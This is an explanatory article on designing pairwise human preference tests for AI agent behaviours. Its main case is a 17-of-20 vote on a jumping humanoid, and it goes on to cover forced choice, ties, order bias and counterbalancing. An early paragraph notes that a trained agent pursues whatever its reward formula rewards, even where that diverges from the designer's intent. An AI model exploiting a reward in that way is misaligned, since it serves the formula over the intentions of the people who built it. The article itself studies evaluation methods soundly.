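# Pairwise human preference tests for comparing AI agent behaviours: randomised order, sample size and what small panels can establish

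## How a two-video preference test works

In a pairwise preference test, people see two items and say which one they prefer, or which one better fits a stated description. Researchers who train AI agents use these tests to compare two ways of training when they have no score to compare them by. They record a video of an agent trained each way, show both videos to a panel of judges, and count how many judges choose each one.

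Many tasks can be scored without a panel. If a simulated humanoid has to run as fast as possible, the simulator can score it by computing how far the body moves in each time step. "Jump like a real human" is harder to score. Height is easy to measure, but a body can leave the ground in ways that no person would, and nobody has an agreed formula for what makes a jump look human. People who watch two attempts can still say which one looks more like a human jump to them.

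### From a method to a clip

An agent is a program that acts in an environment. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual setup, in which the agent receives an observation and takes an action at each step until the episode ends. For a simulated humanoid, the observation is a list of numbers describing the body's position and movement, and the action is another list that drives the joints.

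A trained agent's policy is the rule it has learned for choosing its actions. Training works by trial and error and needs a reward function, a formula that gives a number to what happens at each step. As the agent acts, the computer adds up these numbers and adjusts the policy to raise the total. The agent therefore ends up doing whatever the formula rewards, which may differ from what its designer intended.

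A method is the whole procedure that produces policies, including steps before training such as writing the reward function. Chance affects several of these steps, so running the same method again gives a different policy. A clip is one video of one agent attempting the task once. Judges see only clips, so they never observe the method itself and see only the part of a policy's behaviour that one recording happens to show.

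Choosing between clips began as a way of training agents. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues had people without special expertise compare pairs of short segments of an agent's behaviour, and used the choices in place of a reward function. Agents learned Atari games and simulated locomotion this way, with human feedback on less than 1% of their interactions with the environment. A preference test instead collects the choices after training, to measure how it went. The two uses are easy to confuse because the same study often contains both.

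### The jumping humanoid

One such study, *Few-Shot In-Context Preference Learning Using Large Language Models* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2024), presents ICPL (in-context preference learning), a method in which a language model writes the reward function and people pick videos. For the HumanoidJump task, the model received the code that describes the simulated body and a one-sentence instruction: "to make humanoid jump like a real human."

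In each round of ICPL, a language model writes six reward functions as code. The computer trains an agent on each one and renders a video of it. A volunteer watches the six videos and picks the best and the worst. The language model then receives the reward functions behind those two videos, one as a good example and the other as a bad one. It also receives a record of how the parts of the reward changed during training and a description of how the successive good functions differ. The model uses this to write six new functions for the next round. After the last round, the volunteer chooses a final video from those picked as best in each round. Because every round trains new agents, one experiment took two to three days.

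The reward functions themselves are quite plain. In the trial that Yu and colleagues present as their success, the first one was a sum of four terms:

R = exp(u/0.1) + exp(−d/0.1) + exp(−F/10) + exp(−q/0.1)

Here u is how far the torso rose since the previous step (zero if it fell), d is how far it moved horizontally, F is the contact force on the legs, and q is the size of the average leg-joint position, measured from neutral. The first term rewards upward movement. The other three shrink as the body drifts, presses hard on the ground or moves its leg joints, on average, away from neutral. Later rounds kept the four terms and mostly changed the constants. By the fourth round, the 0.1 in the first term had become 0.04, which raised the reward for a rise of 0.02 units from exp(0.2), about 1.22, to exp(0.5), about 1.65. No term measures likeness to a human. That part of the task came from the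 instruction and the volunteer's picks.

In the most common behaviour, which Yu and colleagues call the "leg-lift jump", the humanoid raises one leg, pushes off with the other and lowers the raised leg late to stay in the air longer. The volunteer's picks mattered because a score based on leaving the ground would probably have favoured this behaviour, which meets a minimal definition of jumping. In the first round the volunteer rejected the leg-lift jump and chose a humanoid that seemed to be trying to jump with both legs but never left the floor. By the fifth and sixth rounds the humanoid was bending both legs and lowering its upper body before take-off.

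Judging behaviour from video is less precise than measuring it. On the running task, one volunteer, who could not see the true scores, picked a humanoid that scored 4.520 over one that scored 5.937, because the two ran in slightly different directions and the slower one looked faster. Yu and colleagues also left one task out of their human trials. It required a robot dog to follow random commands, and viewers had trouble telling from the video whether it did.

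### The baseline and the vote

Yu and colleagues needed a baseline for ICPL to tell whether the volunteers' feedback had helped. On tasks with a score, they could compare numbers. The running humanoid, for example, reached 8.392 with human feedback and 8.306 without it. HumanoidJump had no such score, so they held a vote.

ICPL's opponent was OpenLoop, a stripped-down version in which the language model writes reward functions without feedback on how any of them performed. OpenLoop ran in 5 separate experiments of 6 iterations each, with 6 samples per iteration, which makes 180 reward functions. A volunteer then chose the most preferred video as OpenLoop's final result. This is a fairer comparison than a single unselected attempt, because a language model that writes 180 reward functions may produce a decent one by luck, and a person looking through the results can find it.

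Both videos had therefore already won an earlier selection. Yu, Tan and colleagues (2026) note in the *Reinforcement Learning Journal* version of *ICPL* that their main score on the tasks with simulated preferences also reflects the strongest candidate, not an average run.

Twenty new volunteers, most of them graduate students, then served as judges. Each saw two videos in random order, one from ICPL and one from OpenLoop, and indicated a preference. Seventeen chose ICPL's video and three chose OpenLoop's. (The design had a precedent in the same line of work: in an earlier test of a system called Eureka, 15 of 20 people had favoured one of two humanoids.)

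The paper's description of this result changed between versions. In the preprint, Yu and colleagues write that the vote demonstrates that ICPL "produces behaviors more aligned with human preferences." According to the summary on the journal version's cover page, the participants showed "a clear majority preference for ICPL over an open-loop baseline." The later wording is closer to what happened because it describes what the participants did, whereas the earlier wording describes what the method produces and what humans in general prefer. Yu and colleagues do caution in the preprint's discussion of limitations that the small number of participants in the human experiments may restrict how far the findings generalise.

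### What the preprint leaves out

The preprint describes the vote in one paragraph, and its appendix adds how the volunteers were recruited and who they were. Both omit several details that a reader would need to assess the result or repeat the test.

- **The question.** The judges "indicated their preference." They may have heard "Which do you prefer?" or "Which jumps more like a real human?", and one clip could win on the first question and lose on the second.
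- **The layout.** The videos came in random order, but Yu and colleagues do not report whether they played side by side or one after the other. "Order" could mean left and right, or first and second.
- **The votes by order.** There is no count of how many judges saw ICPL's clip first, or of how those judges voted compared with the rest.
- **The permitted answers.** The votes add up to 20 with no ties. Either every judge had a preference or the format offered no way to express the lack of one.
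- **The briefing.** All volunteers received a detailed explanation of the experiment's purpose. What the 20 judges heard about the two methods, if anything, does not appear.
- **The ICPL clip.** Two volunteers worked on HumanoidJump, and the preprint does not identify which experiment supplied the video that went to the vote.
- **The statistics.** Yu and colleagues give the tally without a significance test or a confidence interval (a range of values for the true preference that fit the votes).

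Even a small study can easily report these details. The *Beyond Blur Supplemental Preprint*, which accompanies a comparison of ways to render images, describes a preference study with only 10 participants, who made 252 choices each. It reports that all conditions were balanced, how often participants chose one method over another, and the result of a two-sided binomial test against chance. A few similar lines would have answered some of the questions about the jumping humanoid.

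### Six premises

The vote shows only which of two videos each of 20 people preferred. Researchers want to draw a conclusion about a method, and the vote is weaker evidence for that than it seems.

The vote estimates the preference share, p, which is the probability that a randomly drawn judge picks method A's clip over method B's. If there is no overall preference, p is 50%. On this panel, 17 of 20 judges (85%) picked method A's clip, but p itself remains unknown because it depends on everyone who could have been on the panel. Even an exact value of p would describe only how people judge these clips.

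To go from "17 of 20 picked this clip" to "this method is better", one has to accept six premises:

1. **The votes express a perceived difference.** The judges saw something in the clips that made one look better to them. They did not pick one merely because the test asked for a pick.
2. **Order did not produce the votes.** The winning clip did not owe its majority to coming first or second, or to standing on the left or the right.
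3. **The judges were neither steered nor unrepresentative.** Nothing in the session pushed them towards one clip, and they choose much as the people covered by the conclusion would choose.
4. **Chance did not produce the votes.** The majority reflects a preference share above 50%, and is not an accident of which 20 people took part and how they happened to vote that day.
5. **The two clips stand for the two methods.** If the researchers ran both methods again and recorded new clips, those clips would tend to draw a similar vote.
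6. **Being preferred means being better in the sense claimed.** If the claim is that the humanoid jumps more like a human, then the clip that people prefer has to be the one with the more human jump.

Strength in one premise does not make up for weakness in another. A panel of 2,000 judges would almost settle whether chance produced the majority, but the judges would still have seen only two clips. Randomising the order does not help if the judges understood the question differently.

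Stronger claims rely on more of the six premises. "Seventeen of these 20 volunteers picked this video" relies on none of them. "People prefer this video" relies on the premises about perception, order, judges and chance. Replacing "this video" with "ICPL", as both versions of the paper do, adds the premise that the clips represent the methods. Interpreting "preferred" as "jumps more like a real human", which was the task, relies on all six.

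## What a forced choice records

In a forced choice, the judge has to pick one of the two clips and can't answer "same" or "don't know". One judge may pick a clip because its jump looks lifelike and the other clip's looks absurd. Another may see no difference and click the left-hand clip just to finish. The tally counts both votes the same way, so it doesn't show which votes reflect a perceived difference.

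Other formats record more than a forced choice does. In a rating, the judge gives each clip a score. *The GENEA Challenge 2022* (2022), a comparison of systems that generate gestures for a speaking avatar, showed judges eight silent clips on a page and asked "How human-like does the gesture motion appear?" Judges answered by setting a slider from 0 to 100 for each clip. In a ranking, the judge puts several clips in order but does not indicate how far apart they are. A third format shows two clips, as a forced choice does, but adds a "no preference" option. Tests with and without this option produce different data, and only those without it force the judge to choose, but ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Paired Preference Test* (2004), an industrial standard for product testing, uses "forced-choice" for both.

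Forced choice comes from psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to what people perceive, where the question usually has a right answer. For example, an experimenter shows a very dim light at the top or bottom of a screen, and the observer has to say which. An observer who sees nothing is right about 50% of the time, but a cautious observer who would always answer "no" to "Did you see a light?" may be right far more often. Forcing the choice can therefore reveal sensitivity that the observer would not have claimed.

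A preference has no right answer to check against. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone pointed out in *Three Psychophysical Laws* that the proportions in such data "are not proportions of 'correct' judgments" but only of similar ones. A 50% result, unlike one for the dim light, could therefore mean either that nobody can tell the clips apart or that half the panel firmly prefers one and half the other.

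Questions about agents fall at various points between these two tasks. "Which humanoid ran faster?" has a correct answer, which the simulator had recorded when one of the ICPL volunteers picked the slower runner. "Which do you prefer?" has no correct answer. "Which jumps more like a real human?" is somewhere in the middle, because people can compare the agents with real human jumps but have no agreed formula for likeness.

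### Thurstone's model

The standard account of how people choose between two options also dates from 1927, in Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. Thurstone started from the observation that someone who compares the same two handwriting specimens on several occasions will not always favour the same one. He concluded that the impression of quality a specimen makes varies around a typical value from one occasion to the next, and that the judge picks whichever specimen makes the stronger impression at that moment.

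For two clips, let the impressions be a and b. Each follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, with means S_A and S_B and standard deviations σ_A and σ_B, and r is the correlation between them. The judge picks A when a − b is above zero. The difference between two jointly normal quantities is itself normal. Its mean is S_A − S_B, and its standard deviation is

σ_D = √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2rσ_Aσ_B)

The probability of picking A is the part of this distribution that lies above zero:

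p = Φ((S_A − S_B) / σ_D)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Reading the formula backwards turns a preference share into a gap between the means. For p = 85%, the gap is 1.04σ_D, because 85% of a normal distribution lies below the point 1.04 standard deviations above its mean. A share of 60% corresponds to a gap of 0.25, 75% to 0.67 and 95% to 1.64. (The Bradley–Terry model, which comes up with comparisons of more than two methods, uses a slightly different curve.)

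Thurstone noted that a judge who feels generous may see more merit than usual in both specimens, which makes the correlation r positive. Contrast lowers r, because an unusually fine specimen can make its neighbour look worse. In his simplest case, he set r to zero and gave both specimens the same standard deviation σ. Then σ_D is √2 times σ, and a share of 85% means that the typical impressions of the two clips are about 1.47σ apart.

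A share expresses the gap only relative to the judges' own inconsistency. Suppose that two clips are identical except that in one of them the humanoid's foot twitches on landing. If every judge notices the twitch and counts it as a flaw, the share will be close to 100%, even though nobody thinks the difference matters much. Two very different jumps can produce a share of 60% if the impressions they make vary a lot. A share of 85% means that judges prefer A in 85% of comparisons, not that A is better by any particular amount.

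Thurstone derived the law for one observer who compares the same pair many times. Applying it to a panel of 20 people who vote once each requires the extra assumption that the impressions of the whole group also follow a normal distribution. He thought this safe "if the group is not split in some curious way with prejudices" about particular features of the specimen. A panel watching a jumping humanoid could easily be split like that, with some judges looking for height and others for bent knees.

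### Three panels behind one count

At least three very different panels fit the result of 17 votes out of 20:

- **A firm panel.** Seventeen judges would pick A every time and three would pick B every time.
- **A wavering panel.** All 20 judges have the same mild leaning. On any occasion, each picks A with a probability of 85%.
- **A guessing panel.** Fourteen judges would always pick A. The other six see no difference and in effect toss a coin, which adds three votes for A on average.

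The expected number of votes for A is 17 in each case. A larger panel does not help, because 2,000 judges in the same proportions would give about 1,700 votes for A whichever description was true. If researchers draw each judge at random from a large population of one of these kinds, each vote has an 85% chance of going to A. Every possible count then has the same probability in all three populations, so no statistical test on single forced votes can tell the populations apart.

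The correct conclusion is different for each panel. In the firm panel, most people prefer A and a minority strongly disagree. In the wavering panel, everyone slightly prefers A. In the guessing panel, nobody prefers B, and three people voted for it only because they had to choose.

A's share of the votes limits how much guessing there can be. If a fraction g of the population chooses by tossing a fair coin, g/2 of the votes go to B even when everyone else prefers A. An 85% share for A leaves 15% for B, so g cannot exceed 30%. The guessing panel above is therefore the extreme case.

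Repeat votes provide the missing information. If each judge compares the same two clips again without being influenced by the earlier answer, the three panels come apart:

| Panel | Picks A twice | Picks each once | Picks B twice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Firm | 17 | 0 | 3 |
| Wavering | 14.45 | 5.1 | 0.45 |
| Guessing | 15.5 | 3 | 1.5 |

These are expected numbers of judges, and the actual counts in a panel of 20 will vary by chance. A wavering panel produces three or fewer split pairs about 21% of the time, so it is easy to mistake for a guessing panel. Several repeats would distinguish the two better than one, although judges who remember their earlier answers may repeat them to be consistent.

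Market researchers have used repeated choices for decades. *Measuring Simple Preferences* (1985) compared ways of arranging repeated forced choices within one session, such as four paired comparisons in a row, to estimate both how well people can tell two products apart and which they prefer. An article in the trade magazine Quirk's describes showing the same pair twice and discarding judges who contradict themselves. In a database of 119 tests, this method found 13 significant differences that simpler procedures would have missed. The article also reports that in many tests 60–80% of people could not tell the products apart. If 70% of a panel guessed and split evenly, the share choosing one product could not rise above 65%, even if everyone else agreed.

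Discarding inconsistent judges, however, limits the result to people who gave the same answer twice, and half of judges who choose at random will do that by chance. Consistency in one test format also may not carry over to another. Compusense (2018), a sensory-testing software company, compared several formats using pairs such as classic and lightly salted chips. Even people who were consistent within one format contradicted themselves across formats.

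### Asking how clear the difference was

Asking a question after each pick takes less effort than repeating the test. Gong, Cho and Varol (2026) asked such questions in *Long-Term Composition of Human-Object Interactions*, when they compared LT-HOI, a system that animates a person carrying out a series of household tasks, with two earlier motion generators, InterDiff and FlowMDM.

The judges were 25 unpaid volunteers who had not worked on the project. Gong and colleagues drew 20 test sequences at random, each with three or four consecutive interactions, and rendered every system's version in the same way. Each screen showed LT-HOI beside one of the other systems, in random left-right order, and the answer buttons stayed locked until both videos had played. The judges then chose which version followed the task list better, which person moved "more like a real human", and which obeyed physics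 better. The instructions did not allow ties. After each choice, the judges also answered "How clear was the difference?" with "clear", "subtle" or "almost a guess". Each judge saw ten pairs, five against each of the two other systems, which gave 750 judgements.

Combining the three criteria, LT-HOI's share of the votes was as follows:

| Judge's description of the difference | Against FlowMDM | Against InterDiff |
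|---|---:|---:|
| Clear | 89.5% of 191 | 98.3% of 231 |
| Subtle | 67.2% of 128 | 93.0% of 100 |
| Almost a guess | 51.8% of 56 | 88.6% of 44 |
| All votes | 76.3% of 375 | 95.7% of 375 |

Against FlowMDM, the near-guesses split 29 to 27, about what coin-tossing would produce. The overall figure of 76.3% therefore combines these votes, which carry almost no information, with a large majority among judges who saw a clear difference. Without the near-guesses, it would be 80.6%.

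The confidence question also helps separate real opposition from unlucky guesses, which a bare count would lump together. Twenty of the 191 "clear" votes went to FlowMDM, and 13 of those 20 were about following the task list. Some judges were sure that FlowMDM had done better on that criterion, perhaps because on some sequences it had.

The InterDiff column is more surprising. Judges who described their choice as almost a guess still picked LT-HOI 39 times out of 44. They were evidently responding to something in the videos, much as the cautious observer can locate a light without being sure of having seen one. Judges who say "almost a guess" are describing how the choice felt, and their votes may or may not be random. The 44 votes are not independent, since one judge could supply several of them, but a split this lopsided is hard to attribute to chance.

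Confidence is also different from strength of preference, since a judge can be certain that one clip is very slightly better. In *DyaDiT* (2026), a study of generated gestures in two-person conversations, sixteen judges picked a clip and then chose between "strongly" and "slightly". The paper treats this as a confidence level, but a judge could just as naturally take the words to mean the size of the difference. A single scale can also record both direction and strength, as in the five-option test described in *Gesture Evaluation in Virtual Reality* (2025). Researchers would ideally ask about confidence to tell a firm panel from a wavering one, but they need to ask about the size of the difference to find out whether it matters.

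### Choices compared with ratings

Ratings can record how strong a preference is. The usual reason for not using them is that people find it easier to compare two movements than to put a number on one. Wolfert, Kucherenko and colleagues (2021) tested this in *To Rate or Not To Rate*, using videos of a gesturing avatar.

Of 130 people recruited online, 100 passed the attention checks. Each judge evaluated ten pairs of videos in both formats, with the order of the formats randomised. In the pairwise format, judges saw two videos side by side and were asked "In which video are the character's movements most human-like?" They could answer left, right or equal, so this was not a strict forced choice. In the rating format, they watched one video at a time and scored it from 1 ("not at all" human-like) to 5 ("extremely"). Some judges compared gesture models that an earlier study had found to be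 close in quality, and others compared models that were far apart.

The larger difference showed up more strongly than the smaller one in both formats. The two formats' rankings of individual videos agreed only moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.46, where 1 would mean identical order and 0 no relation. Averages over 12 judges were more reliable for pairwise choices than for ratings, at 0.77 and 0.62, where 1 is perfect. Judges were also faster with pairwise choices, taking 25 seconds a page instead of 31, although this may be partly because they could play both videos at once only in that format.

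Individual judges agreed little with each other in either format. Agreement adjusted for chance was 0.23 for choices and 0.14 for ratings, where 0 is the level expected by chance. The reliability of the pairwise format therefore came largely from averaging across judges.

Ratings record how good each clip is, which forced choices do not. As Wolfert and Kucherenko point out, a "poor" method can beat a "very poor" one by a large margin, and the votes don't show that both are bad. Seventeen votes out of 20 could come from comparing two excellent jumps or two terrible ones. Rating both clips would settle this but take some extra time, and a study can easily collect ratings after the choice.

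Gesture researchers still collect pairwise votes in large numbers. The public database behind *Towards Reliable Human Evaluations in Gesture Generation* (2026) has grown from 16,000 votes to 20,000.

### Whether to allow ties

Researchers disagree about whether judges should be able to answer "no preference". *RoboGesture* (2026), a study of gestures for humanoid robots, had 100 judges each compare 40 pairs and required them to choose every time. *Motion-Omni* (2026), which evaluated avatars that speak and move, had four judges compare 100 pairs and allowed ties on each criterion.

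The case for forcing a choice is that it records weak preferences people would not bother to report. With a tie button, many of the 44 near-guesses against InterDiff might have become ties, and a preference of nearly 90% would have disappeared from the data. Thurstone also preferred to omit "equal" and "doubtful", because his model needs a proportion of picks for each pair.

Allowing ties lets a test record indifference. If two training methods produce jumps that judges can't tell apart, researchers would want to know, but a forced choice records only votes split between the two. However, judges may also choose a tie out of laziness, so the number of ties would not measure indifference alone.

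Experiments in sensory science, the study of how people perceive food and other products, suggest that people often have the opposite tendency. These experiments use a placebo pair, two samples of the same product presented as if they might differ, so "no preference" is the only answer that fits. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2003), in *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not*, gave such tests to more than 2,000 consumers. When the samples were identical potato chips, only about 30% chose "no preference", and the rest reported liking one chip more. The option's position on the answer sheet made no significant difference, but offering two or three versions of it raised its total to as much as about 60%.

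Other products and countries give different figures. In *Biases in paired preference tests*, Hasegawa, Ishii and colleagues (2019) served identical grapefruit juices to 96 Americans and 192 Japanese. The Americans answered "no preference" 24% of the time and the Japanese 9%. In *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2008) also found that a majority reported false preferences between identical chips, juices or cookies. Having people rate each sample instead reduced the problem only slightly. The scale with the fewest points reduced it most, because two scores are more likely to match when there are fewer numbers to choose from.

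A tie rate therefore means little until researchers know the tie rate for identical items. If 30% of a panel answers "no preference", the other 70% may not have a real preference either, because Jeon and colleagues got the same figure from people comparing a chip with itself. *Paired preference data with a no-preference option* (Christensen, Ennis and colleagues, 2014) discusses the use of this baseline, known as an identicality norm. Comparing results with the norm can reveal a divided panel even when each judge votes only once. Suppose that identical clips draw 30% ties, while the two test clips draw 5% ties and an even split of the remaining votes. A forced choice would give about 50% in both cases, but the lower tie rate indicates that judges see a difference between the test clips and disagree about which is better. The norm has to be well measured, because Christensen and colleagues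 found that one proposed test raises too many false alarms unless the norm comes from a very large sample.

These percentages may not carry over to video. People taste food one sample at a time and compare it with a memory, and two chips from the same bag are never quite the same, whereas two copies of a clip can play side by side and match frame for frame. Researchers who test agents could measure their own baseline by including a pair in which both clips are the same. (An experiment with identical videos, in which an interviewer gave a cue, belongs with the question of what judges know.)

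Researchers also have to decide how to count ties. Another article in Quirk's lists three common treatments: splitting them evenly between the products, splitting them in proportion to the other votes, and dropping them. Suppose that all six indifferent judges in the guessing panel use the tie button, giving 14 votes for A, none for B and six ties. An even split gives A 17 of 20, or 85%. A proportional split gives 20 of 20, and dropping the ties gives 14 of 14. The last two percentages are always equal, but the proportional split counts the six ties as votes for A. The article favours keeping "no preference" as a third category in the statistical test, which in practice gives almost the same result as dropping the ties. Whichever treatment they choose, researchers should report the three raw counts, because a reader cannot recover them from a percentage.

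For a small test of two clips, the LT-HOI format seems the better compromise. Every judge picks a clip and can then say that they were nearly guessing, so the test records both weak preferences and indifference.

Neither format removes the influences that decide a vote when a judge has no preference between the clips. Xia, RiveraQuintero and colleagues (2014), in *Paired Preference Tests with Reversed Hidden Demand Characteristics*, note that researchers who keep only the people who report no preference on a placebo pair are usually left with roughly 20–35% of their sample. On a panel of 20, that would be four to seven judges. When Xia and colleagues changed the instructions and questions so that the test no longer seemed to call for a preference, 80–90% remained. Many of the false preferences therefore came from what people thought was expected of them. Such influences do not always cancel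 out as fair coin tosses do. If the six indifferent judges in the guessing panel all chose the clip on the left, A would win 20 to 0 when shown on the left and 14 to 6 when shown on the right.

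## Order bias, randomised order and counterbalancing

Order bias is a tendency to pick a clip because of its position, regardless of what it shows. It can favour the first or second clip when they play one after the other, and the left or right clip when they play side by side. In layouts where the left-hand clip always starts first, extra votes for it could come from either its starting first or its being on the left.

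### Experiments on order

Much of the evidence comes from two-interval tasks, in which an observer sees or hears two stimuli in succession, such as two tones, and says which one contained a signal or which was higher. According to *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds* (Lesmes, Lu and colleagues, 2015), most laboratories favour such forced choices because an observer's caution should not affect them. The order of the stimuli still can. In *Bias and sensitivity in two-interval forced choice procedures*, Yeshurun, Carrasco and Maloney (2008) re-analysed 17 experiments from three laboratories, ran a new one, and found little support for the claim that the procedure is unbiased. Another re-analysis of published data, *Interval bias in 2AFC detection tasks* (2011), describes order effects as "strong and prevalent".

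Those observers were detecting or comparing simple stimuli. Studies of patient education materials are closer to a test with two clips. In *New Patient Education Video on Colonoscopy Preparation*, Bernstein, Garber and colleagues (2020) showed 232 people, most of them recruited in clinic waiting rooms, a new six-minute video and an existing three-minute one in random order. The viewers then said which would be more helpful to someone considering a colonoscopy. The same group had already run two similar comparisons with printed leaflets, reported in *Evaluating Information Quality of Revised Patient Education Information on Colonoscopy* (Bernstein, Kong and colleagues, 2019). The table gives the share of people who preferred the group's own new or revised version.

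| Material | People | When it came first | When it came second |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Video on preparation | 232 | 64.0% | 77.7% |
| Leaflet on preparation | 178 | 71% | 54% |
| Leaflet on the procedure | 206 | 46.6% | 54.4% |

After adjustment for age, education and other characteristics, the odds of preferring the new video were 2.20 times as high when it came second (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 4.18). The preparation leaflet did better when it came first, with an odds ratio of 3.49. In the third comparison, the difference could be due to chance. One research group, using nearly the same questions on the same subject, found clear order effects in opposite directions.

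The position of options on a page can also bias choices. In *The Hubble Image Similarity Project* (2025), reviewers looked at a reference image and picked similar ones from a page of randomly placed candidates. They favoured candidates near the beginning of each row, and this bias was most apparent in the phase where sets of very similar candidates were common. It had only a small effect on the project's results, but it is a greater risk in a test of two closely matched clips.

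### Why position affects a choice

One explanation for order bias is that people compare the second item with their memory of the first, and that memory drifts towards what they met earlier. In *Contradictory Behavioral Biases Result from the Influence of Past Stimuli on Perception*, Raviv, Lieder and colleagues (2014) used this idea to explain two puzzling results. Their participants heard two tones, one of which was always a 1,000 Hz reference, and said which was higher.

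In one experiment, 49 people compared a reference tone with another tone that was always higher. They were right 75.5% of the time when the reference came first and 83.9% when it came second. In another experiment, with 152 people, the other tone could be higher or lower, and participants instead did better when the reference came first (84.4%) than when it came second (76.2%).

Listeners' memory of the first tone drifts towards the average of past tones, which explains both results. In the second experiment, that average was about 1,000 Hz, the same as the reference, so the memory of a reference heard first stayed accurate. The memory of any other tone heard first drifted towards the reference that followed, making the two harder to tell apart. In the first experiment, past tones averaged more than 1,000 Hz, so the memory of a reference heard first drifted upwards, towards the higher tone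 that came next.

Kelber, Ulrich and colleagues (2026), in *Internal reference updating in visual duration discrimination*, describe a formal version of this account, the internal reference model. The observer compares the second item with

I = g·M + (1 − g)·X₁

where X₁ is the impression made by the first item, M is the internal reference left over from earlier comparisons, and g, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the past. At g = 0 the model reduces to a simple difference between two impressions, as in Thurstone's law.

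Suppose a judge has been watching clips worth about 4 points out of 10, and that g is 0.2. The judge then compares a clip worth 7 with a clip worth 6.5 shown after it. The judge remembers the first as 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 7 = 6.4, and picks the second. If the earlier clips had been worth 9, the judge would remember the first as 7.4 and pick it easily. The bias can favour either the first or the second clip, depending on what the judge watched before them.

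Kelber and colleagues tested the internal reference model against a more flexible rival, in which the second impression can drift as well as the first. Forty observers in each of four experiments judged which of two flashes, or two gaps in a steady light, lasted longer. In every condition they discriminated better when the unchanging standard came first. The internal reference model predicts this result, whereas the rival is only compatible with it. It is unclear how far the finding applies to preferences between clips. If a panel sees only one pair, its impressions cannot drift towards clips from earlier pairs in the session, although its members may remember other animated humanoids.

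Preferences can also carry over from one item to the next. In *Sequential effects in preference decision*, people rated neutral photographs after seeing either an appealing or a less appealing one, and their ratings moved towards their preference for the earlier photograph. A good first clip could likewise make the second seem better, so that the two look closer in quality than they are.

Order bias can also arise without a change in perception. According to *Interval bias in 2AFC detection tasks*, observers are sometimes undecided, and their guesses then favour one of the two answers. The usual account, in which observers apply a slightly shifted threshold to every comparison, fits ordinary forced-choice data equally well, but data from tests that allowed an "undecided" answer favour the guessing account. Guessing would also explain the choices of the Hubble reviewers, who probably chose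 by position when no candidate looked better than the rest. A test that asks how clear the difference was, as Gong and colleagues' did, allows an easy check. If the near-guesses mostly favour one side of the screen, participants have been making them by position.

Haste may increase order bias. In *First Is Best*, Carney and Banaji (2012) offered 207 people at a Boston railway station a choice between two similar pieces of bubblegum, which an experimenter set down one after the other. Of those who had to choose within about a second, 62% took the first piece, compared with 51% of those who had time to think. Carney and Banaji conclude that a preference for firsts operates automatically and that deliberation can override it. The evidence that deliberation can override it is weaker than it looks, because two groups of this size would differ by 11 points or more by chance about one time in nine.

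Because these mechanisms bias votes in different directions, researchers cannot subtract a standard correction from the results. They have to arrange the test so that the bias cannot favour either method.

### A fixed order

Suppose researchers always show method A's clip second. The judges see no difference between the clips, but each has a 70% chance of picking the second one. A then gets 15 or more of 20 votes in 42% of such tests, and 17 or more in 11%. If the judges chose by tossing fair coins, those figures would be 2.1% and 0.13%. A researcher who ignores order bias would therefore often find strong evidence for A when the clips are equally good.

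Adding judges makes this worse, because A's share settles closer to 70% and the result looks more convincing. Researchers cannot detect the problem from the votes, because when A is always second, a slight preference for A among all judges would produce the same counts as a slight preference for the second clip.

Repeating a test in the same order does not reveal order bias. In an example from *MEDit-Bench* (2026), a study of automatic video editing, a language model compared edits made by people with edits made by AI. The human edit won 55.6% of comparisons when it was labelled video A, and 20.2% when the two swapped places. Repeated runs in a single order agreed closely, so a researcher who used only one order would have seen stable results and could have declared either side the winner, depending on the order.

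### What a separate draw for each judge achieves

The remedy is to let chance decide, separately for each judge, which clip takes which position. Take a judge who has no preference and picks the second clip with probability b. With probability ½, A comes second and gets the vote with probability b. With probability ½, A comes first and gets the vote with probability 1 − b. Altogether,

P(vote for A) = ½·b + ½·(1 − b) = ½

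The bias cancels whatever its size, so the experimenter doesn't need to know b. The value of b can also differ from judge to judge, because the same sum works for each of them. Since the draws are independent and the judges vote independently, 20 indifferent judges behave like 20 fair coins, and the usual calculation of how often chance would produce 17 votes is correct. The same argument applies if "left" and "right" replace "first" and "second". *THEval. Evaluation Framework for Talking Head Video Generation* (2025) uses software that assigns each method to the left or right at random for every comparison.

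A single draw for the whole panel does not remove order bias from a test. Suppose the researchers toss one coin, it puts A second, and all 20 judges see that order. Before the toss, each vote had a 50% chance of going to A. After it, every vote is more likely to go to the clip in the favoured position. With b at 70%, one clip or the other gets 15 or more votes in 42% of tests. The toss only makes A and B equally likely to benefit, so the advantages would even out over hundreds of tests with fresh tosses, but not within one test. Yu and colleagues report only that the jumping humanoids were shown in "random order", which could describe either procedure.

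Randomising also leaves the bias in individual votes, which makes real preferences look weaker. If 30% of judges always choose the option on the left and the rest prefer A by 85% to 15%, random positions split the first group's votes evenly on average. A's expected share then falls from 85% to 0.7 × 85% + 0.3 × 50% = 74.5%. The test is still fair to both methods but is less likely to detect the difference between them.

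### Uneven draws and counterbalancing

When the order is drawn independently for each of 20 judges, ten judges get each order only 18% of the time, and the split is 14 to 6 or more uneven 12% of the time.

The proof above still holds because it averages over all possible draws, but that average is less reassuring once researchers know the actual draws. If A came second for 14 of 20 indifferent judges with b at 70%, its expected count is 14 × 0.7 + 6 × 0.3 = 11.6 votes instead of 10. Its chance of getting 15 or more rises from 2.1% to 7.5%.

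Counterbalancing prevents this by fixing the numbers in advance, so that ten judges see A first and ten see it second. The simplest way is to write out ten cards for each order, shuffle them, and give each new judge the next card. Without the shuffle, the first ten judges might all see one order and the last ten the other, and any difference between early and late recruits could not be told apart from an effect of order.

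In a counterbalanced panel, if the judges are indifferent and share a bias b, the expected number of votes for A is 10b + 10(1 − b) = 10 for any b. This holds for the actual assignment of orders, not just on average over possible assignments. Even if every judge picked the second clip, A would get exactly ten votes. Order bias alone is therefore very unlikely to produce a count like 17.

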